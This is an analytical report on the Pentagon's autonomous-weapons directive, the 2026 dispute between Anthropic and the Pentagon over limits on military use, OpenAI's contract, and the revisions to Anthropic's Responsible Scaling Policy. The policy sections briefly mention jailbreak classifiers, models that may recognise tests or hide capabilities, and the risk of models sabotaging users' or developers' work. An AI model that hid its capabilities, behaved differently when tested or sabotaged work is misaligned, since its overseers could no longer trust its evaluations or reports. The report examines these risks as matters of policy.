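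Some of the additions made the policy stricter. The 2012 version required weapons to complete their attacks within a time that matched the commander's intentions, and the new version requires the same of the geographic area. It also specifies when a modified weapon needs a new review and includes the Department's ethical principles for AI. A flowchart and a permanent working group now help officials decide which weapons need approval. Paul Scharre, Horowitz's co-author in 2015, told Breaking Defense that the old version left unclear how to start a review. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought programme managers would treat the clearer procedure as permission to go ahead.

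Other changes loosened it. They added an exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and extended the existing one for defending bases and ships to networked weapons located elsewhere. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could open fire, and no senior official would have had to approve the cannon. The exemption covers only weapons that target equipment, but tanks usually have people inside.

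These exemptions changed which weapons need approval, so they were more than a "clarification." The Department's announcement listed the main requirements but did not mention the exemptions.

Human Rights Watch also objected to several changes of wording. The aim in the 2012 version was to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough to minimise failures, whereas the new version refers to "sufficient confidence". The Department had removed the word "control" in several places. An official said the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment, and that it was cleaner to focus on judgment.

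Human Rights Watch's complaint about "unintended engagements", the accidents the directive exists to prevent, is less convincing. The old definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators had not meant to target, and the new one covers force "against" them. The organisation worried that indirect harm to civilians would no longer count. But the new definition still includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage, and the official said the change was meant to broaden the definition.

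Its main criticism is that neither version explains what an appropriate level of human judgment is or who decides. The first point is correct, but the second is only partly right, because the directive names the officials who decide for weapons that go through the senior review. The directive's purpose does little to clarify the standard either, since the 2023 version defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives.

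### One drone on three missions

A hypothetical drone illustrates what the directive does and does not limit. It carries a warhead, recognises tanks with its camera, and can fly for six hours and up to 50 kilometres from its operator.

On the first mission, scouts have found six tanks in an empty valley. The operator selects that formation and gives the drone 30 minutes to attack it within an area of four square kilometres. The drone counts as a semi-autonomous weapon here because a person has selected a specific target group. If the military intends to use the drone only in this way, the drone needs no senior review.

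Just Security describes a case that becomes difficult when a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. According to the article, it is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. On a strict reading, they may do so only if they can tell which tanks belonged to the formation, because otherwise they would be selecting targets themselves.

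On the second mission, the valley and the 30 minutes are the same, but the commander tells the drone to attack any tank of a certain model. The commander has now chosen a type of target instead of a specific group, so the drone is an autonomous weapon. None of the exemptions applies, because the drone is attacking tanks and not defending anything. A commander who sends it without senior approval or a waiver has breached the directive, no matter how small the valley is.

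Now suppose that senior officials have approved the drone for autonomous attacks. On the third mission, the commander sends it out for six hours to attack any armoured vehicle within its full range, an area of nearly 8,000 square kilometres that includes several towns. If the officials approved it only for attacking tanks in open country, the new targets and surroundings probably differ enough to require another review. If they approved the wider mission, it is much harder to show that anyone has broken the directive. The drone must keep to a time and area that match the commander's intentions, but this commander intends six hours and the drone's full range. The drone also clearly meets the requirement that its design allow for human judgment, since it accepted much tighter limits on the second mission.

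The commander must still use appropriate care and obey the law of war. Even without the directive, that law would forbid the attack if the drone could not reliably tell an armoured vehicle from a bus, or if the likely harm to civilians were excessive. One could also object if the drone had not been adequately tested in towns.

The directive therefore sets a clear limit where the drone starts to select its own targets, and a less exact one where a mission goes beyond what officials approved. It does not set an area between four and 8,000 square kilometres at which the level of human judgment stops being appropriate. The reviewers could set that limit by refusing to approve the wider mission, but the public might not hear about it.

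### The directive and its overseers in 2026

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the 2023 directive. According to Just Security, the Pentagon had 90 days, which put the deadline in early September.

The order revived an argument about definitions. Just Security's article favours keeping the existing categories but argues that the Pentagon should explain how tightly bounded a specific target group must be. It also raises the question of where AI agents that plan operations and propose them to commanders would fit, since the directive defines autonomy by what a weapon does. The directive allows fully autonomous weapons for attack once senior officials approve them, though the article interprets it to mean that the US military does not currently authorise them.

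Meanwhile, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth was changing who manages uncrewed weapons. In July, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that he had ordered a single portfolio manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems. On 30 September, he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but the memo says the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not come. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes guidance he also issued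 in November to speed up the approval of weapons that shoot down drones.

Under the 2023 text, neither the portfolio manager nor the new commander has a vote in the senior review. The reorganisation could still affect how the Department applies the directive, because the command's mission, according to the memo, is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. People with that task have reasons to avoid the review by classifying a drone as semi-autonomous or defensive. A single headquarters could also make it easier to see who is responsible for a bad decision.

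A proposed budget cut may matter more. The directive relies on the Department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to set testing standards and judge whether the weapons the office oversees meet them. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. "Rigorous" testing could then come to mean whatever a much smaller staff can manage, even if the directive doesn't change.

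### An attempt to write the phrase into law

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to advance a draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute. Its clauses on autonomous weapons largely follow a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. They also draw on proposals by Senator Mark Kelly. Kelly wanted to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

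The draft would change the requirements as well as the phrase's legal status, though it would still leave "appropriate" undefined. The directive requires designs that allow for human judgment, whereas the draft would require the Department to "ensure personnel exercise" it. On the drone's third mission, the Department could no longer show compliance just by pointing to the settings that the commander could have chosen. The draft would also require weapons to have certain features, including a way for operators to intervene, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would write the senior review into law and create a store of data on failures and near misses.

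The House bill was less demanding. It would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave more of the detail to the Pentagon. The House passed it by 216 votes to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. The Senate committee's bill stalled on 14 July. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that senators voted 50 to 46 to move towards debating it, short of the 60 votes needed. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still urging Congress to include safeguards on military AI in the final version. The clauses lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

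### Stable or empty?

Defenders of the directive can argue that the meaning of its central phrase has not changed. The Department wrote one standard for everything from ships' guns to drones, and any fixed limit in seconds or square kilometres would be wrong for some of them. Its officials have explained for years that the level of judgment depends on context. On this view, a military that uses a fast automatic defence at sea and a slower procedure over a city is doing what they described and has not abandoned a stricter promise.

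Critics can accept all of that and still object that the phrase constrains very little. The Lieber Institute article warns that a flexible standard may become "more formal than substantive" without minimum review procedures and stricter requirements for the riskiest functions. It cites reports of 20-second target reviews in Gaza, while acknowledging that Israel's systems and rules differ from American ones. If an American unit began to approve targets that quickly, the Department could call the reviews appropriate to the pace of the fighting without changing the directive or contradicting anything its officials have said about it.

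The defenders are right that there is no good evidence of drift in the phrase itself. But a reading that allows both 20 seconds and 20 minutes would stay the same if practice moved from one to the other, so its stability is little evidence of how much judgment operators exercise. The directive's firmer constraints come from the senior review. The Department could show how much those constraints matter, without revealing secret designs, by publishing how many weapons it has reviewed, how many it sent back because they left too little room for human judgment, and how often the Deputy Secretary waived the review.

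## What happened when AI companies' limits on military use met a government customer?

The Department of Defense largely decides for itself what its directive requires, but it buys its most advanced AI models from companies that have set their own limits on military use. In early 2026, the department demanded that one of them, Anthropic, drop its limits. Two other companies had already loosened theirs.

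### Two earlier revisions

Until January 2024, OpenAI banned the use of its models for "military and warfare" purposes. It then published a shorter usage policy without that phrase, a change The Intercept noticed within days. The new policy still barred customers from harming people or developing weapons. OpenAI said it had wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply, and that some national security work, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with the Pentagon's research agency, fitted its mission.

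In 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, Google pledged not to build weapons, or surveillance technology that violated international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025. In a blog post, Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead AI development. In its new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

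After these revisions, OpenAI still had a narrower rule, while Google had replaced named prohibitions with a standard that it applies itself.

### The demand for "all lawful purposes"

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025, the Department signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its terms for the public, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

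That autumn, the Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its remaining restrictions, but not the two prohibitions.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive defended the company's limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons on different grounds. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) He thought mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current AI was too unreliable to run them. He accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our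 national defense", and offered to help the Department with research to make them more reliable. Better technology could therefore remove his main objection to the weapons, but not his objection to surveillance.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would hold a veto over the Department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February, and pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied it was essential to it.

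At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the Department.

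The two sides had been close to an agreement. On the day the letter arrived, Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, emailed Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here." Part of the remaining dispute was over the word "appropriate". Drawing on public and private sources, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that the Department wanted to promise to keep the ability to override or disable the AI "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought this would let the Department decide that no override was appropriate.

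By then, the Department had other suppliers. Elon Musk's company xAI had signed a contract for classified work, and Hegseth's memo would have required that contract to include the "any lawful use" language. OpenAI began negotiating on a Wednesday and signed that Friday evening, 27 February, a few hours after Trump's order.

### The clauses compared

OpenAI published parts of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and claimed that the contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. OpenAI added two clauses on surveillance on 2 March. Anthropic's contract is not public, so the table uses Amodei's description of its limits.

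| Use | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's contract, 27 February | OpenAI's amendment, 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No "mass domestic surveillance", even where the law allows it | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities" | No intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including through bought personal data |
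| Autonomous weapons | No "fully autonomous weapons" with today's AI | The model will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | No change published |
| Everything else | Whatever the usage policy allows | "All lawful purposes" | No change published |

OpenAI also described its limits as "red lines", and the one on weapons is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The contract is weaker, because it prohibits the model only from directing such weapons "independently", and only where another text already requires human control.

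Directive 3000.09 may not require human control, since its standard is human judgment. Suppose OpenAI's model selects the tanks for the drone that may attack any tank of a certain model within a small valley. Department policy does not require a person to choose each target once senior officials have approved the weapon, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the clause doesn't apply. Amodei's limit would apply, because nobody selects or approves the individual targets.

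The condition also lets the customer change the limit. If the Department removed a requirement for human control from its policy, the contract would permit more uses of OpenAI's model without any change to its text. Similarly, if the hospital had promised its software supplier that a doctor would review each scan "where hospital policy requires", its managers could end the reviews by rewriting that policy, and the supplier would have no grounds for complaint. In June, a little over three months after OpenAI signed, Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, which gave it an opportunity to make such a change.

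### Does the contract freeze the law?

OpenAI anticipated this objection and said that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so that any use of its models must meet those standards even if the government later changes them.

The published clauses give this claim little support. Only one includes the date of a policy, citing "DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)" in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment. The sentence on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date, and the permission for all lawful purposes refers to "applicable law", which would ordinarily mean the law in force when the Department uses the model. The surveillance clause mentions acts of 1947 and 1978, but those years are part of the acts' usual names and don't exclude later amendments.

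Howard and Versweyveld (2026) also pointed to the words "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law" in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* Mowshowitz found that almost all the legal opinions he had seen rejected OpenAI's reading. He was confident that the surveillance clause did not lock in existing law, but could see a case that the reference to the directive locked in the 2023 version. An unpublished clause might also settle the matter in OpenAI's favour. Even then, the contract would preserve a directive that already allows autonomous weapons with senior approval.

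OpenAI has better protection in the parts of the deal that do not depend on the Pentagon's policy. It runs the models only in the cloud, not on weapons, keeps control of the software that screens requests, and involves staff with security clearances. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic thought the cloud restriction made no difference, because the military would run the models for such weapons in the cloud anyway.

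If the contract entitles the Department to all lawful uses, OpenAI might breach it by building screening software that blocks a lawful request. Mowshowitz says both sides in the Anthropic negotiations believed this, which is why they cared so much about the wording. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safeguards, but the clauses it published do not include that right.

### Lawful but outside the principle

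Amodei's example of bought data shows how allowing "all lawful purposes" can conflict with a ban on mass surveillance. US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One record may show only that a phone was near a clinic on a Tuesday, but AI can automatically combine millions of such records into a picture of each person's life, across a whole population.

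Amodei argued that where this is legal, it is "only because the law has not yet caught up" with AI. When people had to assemble the records by hand, the work involved limited how many people an agency could examine, whatever the law allowed. AI removes that limit without changing the law. An agency could buy the records, run them through a model, and do what most people would call mass surveillance without violating any statute.

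Analysis of bulk data on Americans seems to have been the main obstacle at the end of the negotiations. According to Mowshowitz, the Department offered to drop most uses of "as appropriate" but insisted on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. Anthropic was willing to allow some work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but not this analysis. Yet on 2 March, the Department accepted a clause from OpenAI that rules out using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" for deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans.

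Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, thought this clause went further than current law if the Department applied it in good faith. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he also imagined how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer would evade it. The lawyer would argue that "surveillance" has its technical meaning from the 1978 act, which covers intercepting communications but not analyzing bought records. The lawyer would also argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" suggest watching someone over time, so they don't cover a single query about who visited a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York.

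The first argument is weak, because the clause explicitly covers bought data and would achieve little if analysing such data could never count as surveillance. The second is more plausible. An agency could run a thousand separate queries and claim that it had never monitored anyone. OpenAI could terminate the contract over this, but it would have to find out about the queries and be willing to lose the customer.

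### The government's case

Hegseth objected above all to a company setting the limits, writing that the fate of the armed forces was not for "unelected tech executives" to decide. In a democracy, voters elect the president and Congress, Congress makes the law, and the armed forces answer to both. Anthropic's executives don't answer to voters, so if they can forbid a use of force that the law allows, they hold a power that nobody elected them to exercise. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, also said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Department, "not a tech company", in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

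The government also argued on practical grounds that a commander cannot rely on a tool if its maker might object during a mission. Michael said Anthropic had told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Thayer (2026) made a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. He argued that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates "operational uncertainty" if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

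Officials also argued that existing rules already addressed Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI reported that the Department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, and the directive requires testing and senior review of autonomous weapons. On this view, a company's limits would either repeat the law or add vague terms to it. For example, "mass domestic surveillance" is not a standard term in American law, so officers would have had to guess what Anthropic meant by "mass".

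OpenAI and Google had both rewritten their limits on military use without asking anyone's permission, so the government can also argue that the public cannot rely on suppliers to keep a principle in place for long.

These are good reasons for the Department to buy from someone else, and Amodei accepted that it could. He agreed that the Department "makes military decisions", and offered to help it move to another supplier. A company that declines to sell its product for one purpose does not prevent the military from pursuing that purpose by other means. Mowshowitz adds that defence contracts ordinarily restrict how a product is used, and that the "all lawful use" clause was the unusual request.

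The claim that existing rules were enough is less convincing. The Department writes its own policy on autonomous weapons and can change it without a vote in Congress. And if the law had already forbidden the analysis of bought data that Anthropic feared, the Department would have lost nothing by promising not to do it.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had used two statutes against it. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's and Hegseth's measures that month, and on 27 August she ruled them unlawful. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The first statute did not allow Hegseth to ban every military contractor from doing business with Anthropic.

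Her ruling also says that once the Department had installed a Claude model, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what users asked it. The two limits existed only in the contract, and the company relied on the Department to observe them. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the government later dropped that argument and said instead that the company might deliver a sabotaged update.

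The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, went the other way. On 8 April, it declined to suspend the designation under the second statute, a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. In the order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judges described Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses as the "impetus" for the designation. But they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

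On 25 September, the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that the Department had "ample support" for regarding Claude as a risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse still expected the full court to agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

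The two rulings can stand together because they concern different statutes. The 2018 law lets the Department keep Claude out of its own systems, but Lin's ruling bars the government from enforcing the wider boycott. Both courts ruled on how the government could treat a supplier that insisted on limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Neither had to decide what those terms mean, which leaves that question to the next negotiation.

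### Which limits survived

Anthropic kept both of its limits, although it had already given up most of its other restrictions on military use. As a result, it lost the customer to whom the limits applied. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the migration of these workloads was nearly complete. The following month, the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, including for the intelligence analysis that Claude had done within Maven (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, Prensa Libre, 2026).

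Anthropic estimated, in evidence the government did not rebut, that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but Lin's injunction prevented most of that loss. Other parts of the government remained interested in Anthropic's work. White House officials discussed its new Mythos model with Amodei in April, and news reports that month said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. Curi reported in September that the administration was still not fully united on the company (*Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026).

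OpenAI kept the Pentagon as a customer but accepted limits that depend largely on the Pentagon's own rules. In the days after it announced the deal, ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300 per cent and Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States for a while, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*. OpenAI strengthened the surveillance clauses within three days of signing. It said it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that it had rushed the deal. The timing suggests that the public backlash played a part, but the published amendment did not change the weapons clause.

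Competition explains much of the difference between the two outcomes. While Claude was the only large language model running on the military's classified networks, the Department had reason to keep negotiating. Once OpenAI and xAI had signed, Anthropic could still refuse to take part in mass surveillance or autonomous warfare, but it could do little to stop the Department from using AI for them. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case in a personal capacity, but their employers did not insist on Anthropic's terms. If they had, the Department might have had no equally capable supplier.

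## What became of the promise to scale responsibly?

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It gave up the main limit it had set on itself, a promise to stop building more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. The company later lost the Pentagon as a customer because it would not drop two limits on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic did not mention the Pentagon in its published reasons for changing the RSP, which concern what happened to the promise over two and a half years.

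### How an if-then commitment works

The first RSP, published in September 2023, consisted largely of if-then commitments. If a model reached a specified level of capability, Anthropic had to have specified safeguards in place. A capability threshold described something dangerous that a model might be able to do, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon. A model that crossed a threshold moved up to a higher AI Safety Level (ASL), and each level had its own required safeguards. Some protected against misuse by customers, and others protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without Anthropic's restrictions. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to pause.

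The policy also tried to make sure that Anthropic would discover a danger before it had built the dangerous model. The company had to test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power combined with improvements in algorithms). A model passed only if it would still be safe with six times the effective compute, so the next test would come before the company had used up that margin.

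Suppose a test in March showed that the next model would cross the bioweapons threshold, and the security team needed until September to protect the model's weights. Under the 2023 text, Anthropic would have had to wait six months, even if a rival released an equally capable model in April. Only an extreme emergency could justify loosening the rule.

Anthropic hoped that the promise would make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that rivals would copy it. It also expected the thresholds to serve as public warnings. When a model reached one, the company would show governments its evidence and ask them to require the same safeguards of everyone.

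Some of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. It put the full set of ASL-3 safeguards into use in May 2025. The company credits the RSP with making it do this work.

### From version 1.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. The table lists the main changes, taken from the change logs in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

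| Version | Before | After | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests specified in advance, with a sixfold margin | An "affirmative case" that a model is "sufficiently far" from the threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and nobody can yet calculate a precise margin |
| 2.0 | Tests at least every three months | At least every six months' worth of improvements | The shorter deadline favoured frequent tests over good ones |
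| 2.1, March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards move up a level | Thresholds do not fall neatly into levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It need not stop any sophisticated insider, or any insider working for a state | Theft by employees adds little to the risks that ASL-3 addresses |
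| 3.0, February 2026 | Keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable, whatever rivals do | Recommend this to the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone | One company's pause may leave less careful developers in front |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Higher bioweapons threshold: AI can "significantly help" skilled teams to cause a disaster far worse than COVID-19 | AI can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, and the disaster need only be as bad as COVID-19 | To follow the actual threat more closely |
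| 3.4, July 2026 | AI research threshold: progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help | It must also be twice the fastest sustained pace seen before AI helped much | The threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement |

Version 2.0 turned several rules into standards. Under the 2023 text, an outsider with access to the records could have checked whether Anthropic had run the listed tests on time and with the right margin, but under version 2.0 they would have had to judge whether an argument was good enough.

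When it published version 2.0, Anthropic also admitted that it had broken some of the old rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one field it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged that none of this had made its models less safe, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of its own compliance. The revision therefore allowed some conduct that the old rules had forbidden. Loosening rules in this way can still be honest learning, since a three-day delay does no harm and a margin that nobody can calculate offers no protection. Version 2.0 also added a new threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

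Dropping the commitment in version 2.1 had more lasting effects. The commitment would have required Anthropic to specify how to recognise the next level of danger while that level was still some way off. In February 2026, the company still described its higher safety levels as "largely undefined", though it was much closer to needing them.

Version 2.2 changed only a footnote, and Anthropic called it a minor revision. But the change meant that the company's ASL-3 security no longer had to protect against, for example, a skilled engineer who decided to steal a model for money. Anthropic argued that a biological attack became more likely mainly when large numbers of people could use an unguarded model, and that this would more likely happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards for anyone who knows it. This argument is plausible, but Anthropic made the change on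 14 May 2025, eight days before it first declared that a model was under ASL-3 protection. An outsider can't tell whether the threat analysis or the approaching deadline led to the narrower standard.

### What replaced the promise to pause

Version 3.0 divides the old commitment into what Anthropic recommends for every leading developer and what it plans to do itself. For AI that can automate research, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that even users backed by the most powerful states could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about level 4 of the five-level scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold includes ambitious security research, central records of all critical AI development, and systematic checks on Claude's behaviour. The company does not guarantee that this work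 will be enough.

The company sets out this work in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals with target dates. These are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic reports on whether it meets them and promises to try not to lower a goal just because it has missed it. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as good as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic set the goal in February 2026 with a deadline of 1 January 2027, and recorded it as completed on 6 October. The goal was specific enough for the company to fail, unlike that of keeping risks "acceptable".

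Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them, and explain why the benefits of continuing justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances, but the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

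An appendix still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research) and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until it can make the argument too.

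The policy requires no delay in the situation that people in the industry usually describe, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic remained free to pause when the policy did not require it, and "would strongly consider" doing so. The company said this had always been true, and it was, because a company does not need a policy to allow it to pause.

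### When nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the line

Besides citing competition, Anthropic justified the rewrite by saying it had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not establish whether they had passed it, a situation it called the "zone of ambiguity".

In biology, for example, Claude now passes most of the quick tests, so Anthropic can no longer use them to argue that the risk is low. But a model that answers hard questions about viruses may still be unable to guide a beginner through growing one. To find out, Anthropic supported a large trial in a working laboratory. The results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time a trial ends.

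An if-then commitment depends on someone being able to establish whether the "if" has been met. When nobody can, how the company chooses to treat the doubt determines what the promise means in practice. For biological weapons, Anthropic treated doubt as a reason to apply the stricter safeguards. This was cautious, but it undermined the plan to use thresholds as public alarms, because a government is less likely to act when a company says its model might be dangerous than when the company can show that it is.

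The threshold for AI research was even harder to assess. Under version 2.2, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, Anthropic had to identify the main risks of that model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, "does not cross this threshold". It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

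This is the nearest thing to interpretive drift in the RSP's history. Since version 2.0, the policy had called for a case that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold. A company meets a lower bar if it finds only that a model has not crossed the threshold and says it can hardly be confident of that. Anthropic reduced the practical effect by publishing a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' or developers' work. The report covered much of what the threshold would have required, but Anthropic published it under a separate promise, made when it launched the previous model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the entry-level threshold, kept a higher one for AI research, and required the company to report on the risk of sabotage.

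Anthropic then rewrote the higher threshold twice. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling either researchers' productivity or progress itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified progress, measured against the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI. It also counted the threshold as crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

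Version 3.4 made the comparison stricter. Suppose that more computing power and better algorithms used to increase effective compute ninefold each year, but the easy improvements have run out, so that without AI's help the increase would now be threefold. With AI's help it is still ninefold. One year therefore brings as much progress as two years would without AI, which counts as a doubled pace under version 3.1. Version 3.4 also requires double the old ninefold pace, which would mean an 81-fold increase in a year, so this example would not count.

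Anthropic explained that the threshold should mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating rate. If AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may well continue at a steady pace. The explanation fits the stated purpose, but the change made the threshold harder to reach when the company was getting close to it.

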